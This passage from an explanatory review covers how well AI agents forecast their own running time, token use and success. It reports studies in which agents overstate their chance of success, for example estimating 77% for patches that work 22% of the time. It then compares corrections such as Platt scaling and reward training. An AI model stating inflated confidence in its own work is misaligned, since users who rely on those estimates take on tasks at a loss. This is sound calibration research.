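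The agents gave single numbers rather than intervals, but their errors indicate how wide a well-calibrated interval would have to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval centred on that scale around a 15-minute forecast from Sol would have to run from about 1 minute to 3.5 hours. Dividing the forecast by 3 first would narrow the interval to between about 40 seconds and 36 minutes, and would reduce Sol's typical error to a factor of about 2.6. Similar corrections would hardly help Fable and Astra, because most of their error varies from task to task.

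Older models made larger errors on shorter tasks. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, such as writing a short piece of code. The two stronger models tended to overestimate the time, with a median forecast of 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The two small open models tended to underestimate it, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and the small models' forecasts had no reliable correlation with the actual times.

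GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by how hard a task sounded. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder took less time, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of the pairs.

### Why too few tokens but too many minutes?

One likely reason agents forecast too few tokens is that they don't account for rereading. In the system that Bai and colleagues tested, the model receives the whole conversation again in every round. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 20 rounds, but the model has read 1,050,000 tokens in total. An agent that estimated only the final length would forecast about a tenth of its input tokens. This would explain why the agents underestimated input tokens most, though Bai and colleagues did not test whether the agents reason this way.

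Rereading can't explain the intervals in *BAGEN* that were too low, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens in each turn. Perhaps the models estimated the tokens needed for a run in which everything works, and left out mistakes and repeated attempts. People make a similar error when they underestimate how long their own projects will take. This explanation is also conjecture, and the omission alone would make forecasts of running time too low as well.

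A forecast of minutes also depends on an assumption about speed. Garikaparthi argues that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people but have no access to their own running speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. A model that assumes much too low a speed can forecast too long a time even when it underestimates the work. For example, an agent that writes 30,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second needs about 6 minutes, but it will forecast about 17 minutes if it predicts 20,000 tokens at 20 per second.

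Two results from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit this account. In an earlier experiment, Claude Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models evidently expected to be faster than people, but they may have underestimated how much faster. In the other experiment, the agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. With timestamps and other clues in the transcript, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without them, it was off by a factor of 5.4, although it could still see the steps it had taken. However, most of that error came from exam questions, and removing the clues also removed the model's hidden reasoning.

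Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't claim to know where agents' sense of time comes from. The studies of tokens and minutes also used different models and tasks, which may account for part of the contrast. No study had the same agent forecast both tokens and minutes for the same task. An experiment could test the explanation by collecting both forecasts and telling the agent its speed in tokens per second for half of the tasks. If a wrong assumption about speed is the cause, knowing the speed should shorten the agent's forecasts of minutes and leave its forecasts of tokens as low as before.

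## Whether wider intervals correct an overestimate of success

Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to review its finished software patches and give a single probability that each one worked. Its estimates averaged 77%, but only 22% of the patches worked. Suppose an agent with the same record also gave a range of 67% to 87% for its success rate. That range would be 20 points wide, and its centre would be 55 points too high.

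To include 22% without moving its centre, the range has to extend 55 points in each direction. It then runs from 22% to 132%, or in practice to 100%, because a success rate can't be higher. The new range contains the true rate, but only at its lower limit, and it gives almost no information because it excludes only rates below 22%.

### What a wider range does to a decision

Suppose a completed task is worth 100 and each attempt costs 50, whether or not it succeeds. At a success rate p, the user gains an average of 100p − 50 per task. The agent's estimate of 77% implies an average gain of 27, but the true rate of 22% results in an average loss of 28.

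Uncertainty about p doesn't change this calculation. The average of 100p − 50 depends only on the average of p, so a narrow range and a wide one that both average 77% give the same result, 27.

The cap at 100% does lower the average. If the user treats every rate from 22% to 100% as equally likely, the average is 61% and the expected gain is 11, so she still runs the agent. If an attempt cost 70 instead, widening the interval would turn an expected gain of 7 into an expected loss of 9, and she would rightly decline. But her decision would change because the scale ends at 100%, so she would also decline an agent that gave the same range and really did complete 77% of its tasks.

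Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, does something similar to single probabilities. In its usual form, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a positive constant. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 77% is odds of about 3.3 to 1. Because the logarithm is zero at 50%, dividing it can pull an estimate towards 50% but never past it.

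In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) applied temperature scaling to an agent answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. They measured the agent's confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in its last step. Their reported scores imply that this confidence averaged about 79%, although only about 10% of the answers were right. The scaling lowered the average to about 53%. With the costs above, a user would still expect to gain 3 per task but would lose 40.

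Models' own decisions depend on the centre of the interval in the same way. In the job-offer experiment by Barkan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates after failures, kept accepting too many jobs and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, the ideal share, by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, which has much the same effect as lowering every estimate, but no better at telling which jobs it could do.

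### A wide range as a warning

The best argument for widening is that a very wide range serves as a warning not to rely on the agent. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, makes this argument for sets of answers. The method samples a system's answer to the same question several times, perhaps ten, and ranks the different answers by frequency. It then uses questions with known answers to find how many of the top-ranked answers a set must contain to include an acceptable one 90% of the time. If B came up seven times and C three times, and the required number is two, the user receives both.

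A system that often ranks a wrong answer first needs larger sets, so the user can see from their size that something is wrong. If another model judges the answers instead, the user may miss the problem. In Mouzouni's tests, language models used as judges approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers.

The warning works here because the error can go only one way. No answer can rank higher than first, so a larger set always indicates a worse system. A wider range for a success rate doesn't, because the stated rate can be too high or too low. Suppose two agents both state 50%, but one completes 22% of its tasks and the other 78%. Widening each range evenly until it reaches the true rate gives 22% to 78% for both. The ranges are identical, even though the user loses 28 per task with one agent and gains 28 with the other. Their width shows how large the error may be, but not whether the stated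 rate is too high or too low.

Mouzouni states that the method doesn't remove a system's bias. If the required depth is two or more, the method also flags every question on which the system gave the same answer ten times, to show that the right answer may be missing. The warning then applies to the system as a whole and doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

The same labelled questions yield a more useful number, which Mouzouni calls the reliability level. It is the number of questions on which the most frequent answer was acceptable, divided by one more than the total number of questions. It was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics and 66.5% for the small GPT-4.1-nano on a broad multiple-choice exam. An agent that got 22 of 100 labelled tasks right would have a reliability level of 21.8%. This estimate of its success rate would be enough to make the decision without an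 interval.

A warning is enough when the user would respond the same way to any unreliable agent, for example by having a person check every result. It is also enough if it persuades her to run a trial. Ten trial tasks with the 22% agent would cost her 280 on average, compared with 28,000 for a thousand tasks, and about 95% of such trials would produce fewer than five successes. But the trial helps by measuring the success rate, which she needs to correct the centre of the interval.

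### Shifting the log-odds

Shifting the log-odds lowers every estimate but keeps it between 0% and 100%. The odds are 3.35 at 77% and 0.28 at 22%, so the correction divides the odds by 11.9, which subtracts 2.47 from their natural logarithm. Subtracting 55 points from every estimate would be simpler, but it would turn 50% into −5%.

| Stated probability | After subtracting 55 points | After dividing the odds by 11.9 |
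|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5% | 8% |
| 67% | 12% | 15% |
| 77% | 22% | 22% |
| 87% | 32% | 36% |
| 95% | 40% | 62% |
| 99% | 44% | 89% |

The correction moves the range from 67%–87% to 15%–36%. The new range is about as wide, but it contains the true rate, and all of it is below the 50% at which the user breaks even. (Conformal correction could also move the range if it adjusted each end separately and had enough past ranges.) For single tasks, the correction amounts to a stricter rule: the user accepts a task only if the agent states more than about 92%.

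If the agent's estimates vary a lot, a developer should fit the shift to the outcomes instead of calculating it from the two averages. Suppose the agent states 95% on half its tasks and 59% on the others, so its average is still 77%. Dividing the odds by 11.9 lowers these estimates to 62% and 11%, which average 36%. To bring the average down to 22%, the developer would have to divide the odds by about 29.

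A shift also assumes that differences between the agent's estimates mean something. If the agent can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, the tasks it rates at 95% will succeed only 22% of the time, and the user will lose money on them. Platt scaling, a common method, therefore fits two numbers to past outcomes:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The adjustment is a pure shift when b = 1 and temperature scaling when a = 0. When b = 0, every task gets the same probability, whatever the agent's estimate. As long as b is positive, the estimates stay in the same order, so the AUROC, which measures discrimination, doesn't change.

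Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, applied Platt scaling to the confidence estimates of an agent built on Google's Gemma 4 31B. In 201 customer-service tasks, the agent stated its confidence at each step, nearly always as 90%, 95% or 100%. On a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors very heavily, the raw estimates scored 5.66 points worse than a constant forecast of the success rate, and the corrected ones scored 0.008 points better. The AUROC changed by only 0.01, well within chance. Almost all of the error was in the level of the estimates, and after the correction removed it, they predicted success barely better than the agent's overall success rate did.

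In the 77% example, a user who believes the raw estimates attempts every task and loses 2,800 per hundred tasks. If she corrects the average estimate but the estimates don't separate the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail, she attempts none and breaks even. If the estimates separated them perfectly, she would attempt only the 22 tasks that succeed and gain 1,100.

### One correction for each model and kind of task

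The shift measures one model's error on one kind of task. Suvarna and colleagues gave terminal tasks to three models, and their results show what happens when the model or the kind of task changes. The table shows each model's average estimate on the harder benchmark after applying the shift that would correct its average estimate on the easier one.

| Model | Odds divided by | Stated on the harder benchmark | After correction | Actual success rate |
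|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.3 | 77% | 60% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 2.7 | 56% | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.5 | 63% | 24% | 22% |

The corrections carry over well from one benchmark to the other, although both contain the same general kind of task. Each model needs its own correction, however. On the easier benchmark, applying GLM's correction to Qwen's estimates would leave their average 22 points too high, and applying Qwen's correction to GLM's estimates would make their average 20 points too low.

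Even for one model, it matters when the estimate is requested. Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average. Dividing the odds by 11.9 lowers that to about 89%, which is still 67 points too high.

A correction fitted to questions from one source can worsen calibration on questions from another. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, fitted Platt scaling to a Qwen model's forecasts on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency among forecasts of similar size. The correction reduced this error from 0.111 to 0.079 on later questions from those sites, but raised it from 0.097 to 0.148 on questions from another market, Kalshi.

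A developer can estimate the shift roughly from little data. With 30 graded tasks, the standard error of a 22% success rate is about 8 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from both 50% and 77%. Repeating the measurement is therefore practical whenever the model, the prompt or the type of task changes.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Changing the prompt does not require data on past outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to search a finished patch for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the probability that it worked. With the ordinary prompt, reviewers only had to judge whether the patch was correct.

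| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate, ordinary review | Estimate, bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. In the example with a break-even rate of 50%, only Claude's average falls far enough to change the decision. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

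Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence for patches that worked with the drop for those that failed, to see whether the reviewers had learned anything about particular patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the bug-search prompt lowered them by about the same amount whether or not the patch worked. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews corrected the overestimate better, with a calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30 for the bug search. With an error that low on a hundred tasks, the corrected estimates were probably nearly all close to the 35% success rate.

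Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. A larger drop for failing patches is what one would hope for, but these differences could be due to chance (the p-values are 0.18 and 0.09). One of the failing patches was a one-line change that added an identifier to a list of fields. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would drop the new field from the output and gave it 25%.

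Estimates that overstate success more can still rank tasks better. Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates made before an attempt with those from the ordinary review. For GPT, taking the lower of the two reduced the overestimate to 29 points but gave an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher gave an overestimate of 44 points and an AUROC of 0.68, the highest AUROC of any method they tried with GPT. If that difference is real, a developer with past outcomes should prefer the more biased estimate and use those outcomes to correct its level.

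### Training on outcomes

Hathidara trained the small household-task agent to state better probabilities in the first place. The agent attempted each task six times and stated at every step how likely that attempt was to succeed. The reward for each statement was

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average, this reward is highest when the agent states the true probability. An agent with a 22% chance of success earns about 0.53 by stating 77% and 0.83 by stating 22%.

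Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an added term that affected the spread of the probabilities. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so the overestimate shrank from 42 percentage points to between 3 and 11. The success rate stayed at about 20%. A control version that rewarded only the correct format left the overestimate as large as before.

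Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the mean squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. An agent that always stated its 20% success rate would have scored about 0.161.

Discrimination also improved, but less, with the AUROC for those early steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The trained agent recognised sooner which tasks it would fail, and its probabilities at the first step became informative. But it was no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a second environment, made up of text-based games, that ability improved at the start of attempts, but the gain faded as the attempts went on.

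### Calibrators that use more than the stated number

A separate model can improve the ranking as well as the level if it has information that the agent's stated probability leaves out. Zhang and colleagues gave a simple statistical model 48 features of an agent's whole run, such as how its token probabilities changed from step to step. On short factual questions, the model's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, where temperature scaling had stalled at about 53%, the model's calibration error was only 0.03. But its AUROC there was 0.64, barely above the 0.61 for stated confidence, and its squared error was about what a constant forecast of 10% would get.

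A low calibration error can therefore coexist with no discrimination at all. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared several calibrators on small coding agents. These are the results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 36% of its Python tasks:

| Information used | Calibration error | AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, averaged into one number | 0.002 | 0.52 | 0.230 |
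| Token probabilities throughout the run | 0.038 | 0.65 | 0.218 |
| Internal activations when the agent chose its actions | 0.040 | 0.78 | 0.179 |

The calibrator with the lowest calibration error does no better on squared error than always stating 36%, which would score 0.229. A user who relied on it would avoid attempting tasks at a loss but couldn't identify profitable ones. She could identify them with the calibrator based on activations, although its calibration error is the highest of the three. That calibrator needs access to the model's internals. It also scores a run from the actions already taken, so it is more useful for deciding whether to trust a result than whether to start.

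For groups of agents, too, correcting confidence can lower calibration error without improving AUROC. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) measured confidence in the most popular answer by the share of agents that voted for it. Correcting that share against past outcomes cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.07, but Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged at 0.73. A calibrator that also used information about how the agents had come to agree raised the AUROC to 0.84.

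The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator of Dai and colleagues produces a corrected centre and a width. A small language model reads a question and another model's forecast, then gives a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of the distribution is the new forecast, and its variance measures how uncertain that forecast is. On forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator reduced the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027 and raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error almost as much, to 0.034, but did not change the AUROC. Forecasts with a larger variance also tended to have larger errors. The tests covered public events, not agents' own tasks.

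Dai and colleagues found that they couldn't learn the width from outcomes alone. Suppose two distributions have a mean of 60%, but one puts 90% of its probability between 49% and 71%, and the other between 25% and 90%. A single yes-or-no outcome is equally likely under both, so it can correct the mean but provides no evidence about the width. Dai and colleagues therefore took the width from human forecasts, based on how much forecasters disagreed on Metaculus and how much prices moved on Polymarket.

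For agents, repeated attempts could supply that evidence. If every task with an estimate of 60% really has a 60% chance of success, then 32 attempts at each should mostly produce between 15 and 24 successes. If the counts ranged from 8 to 29, that would mean the true rates differ widely between tasks, so the range for any one task should be wide even after the developer corrects its centre.
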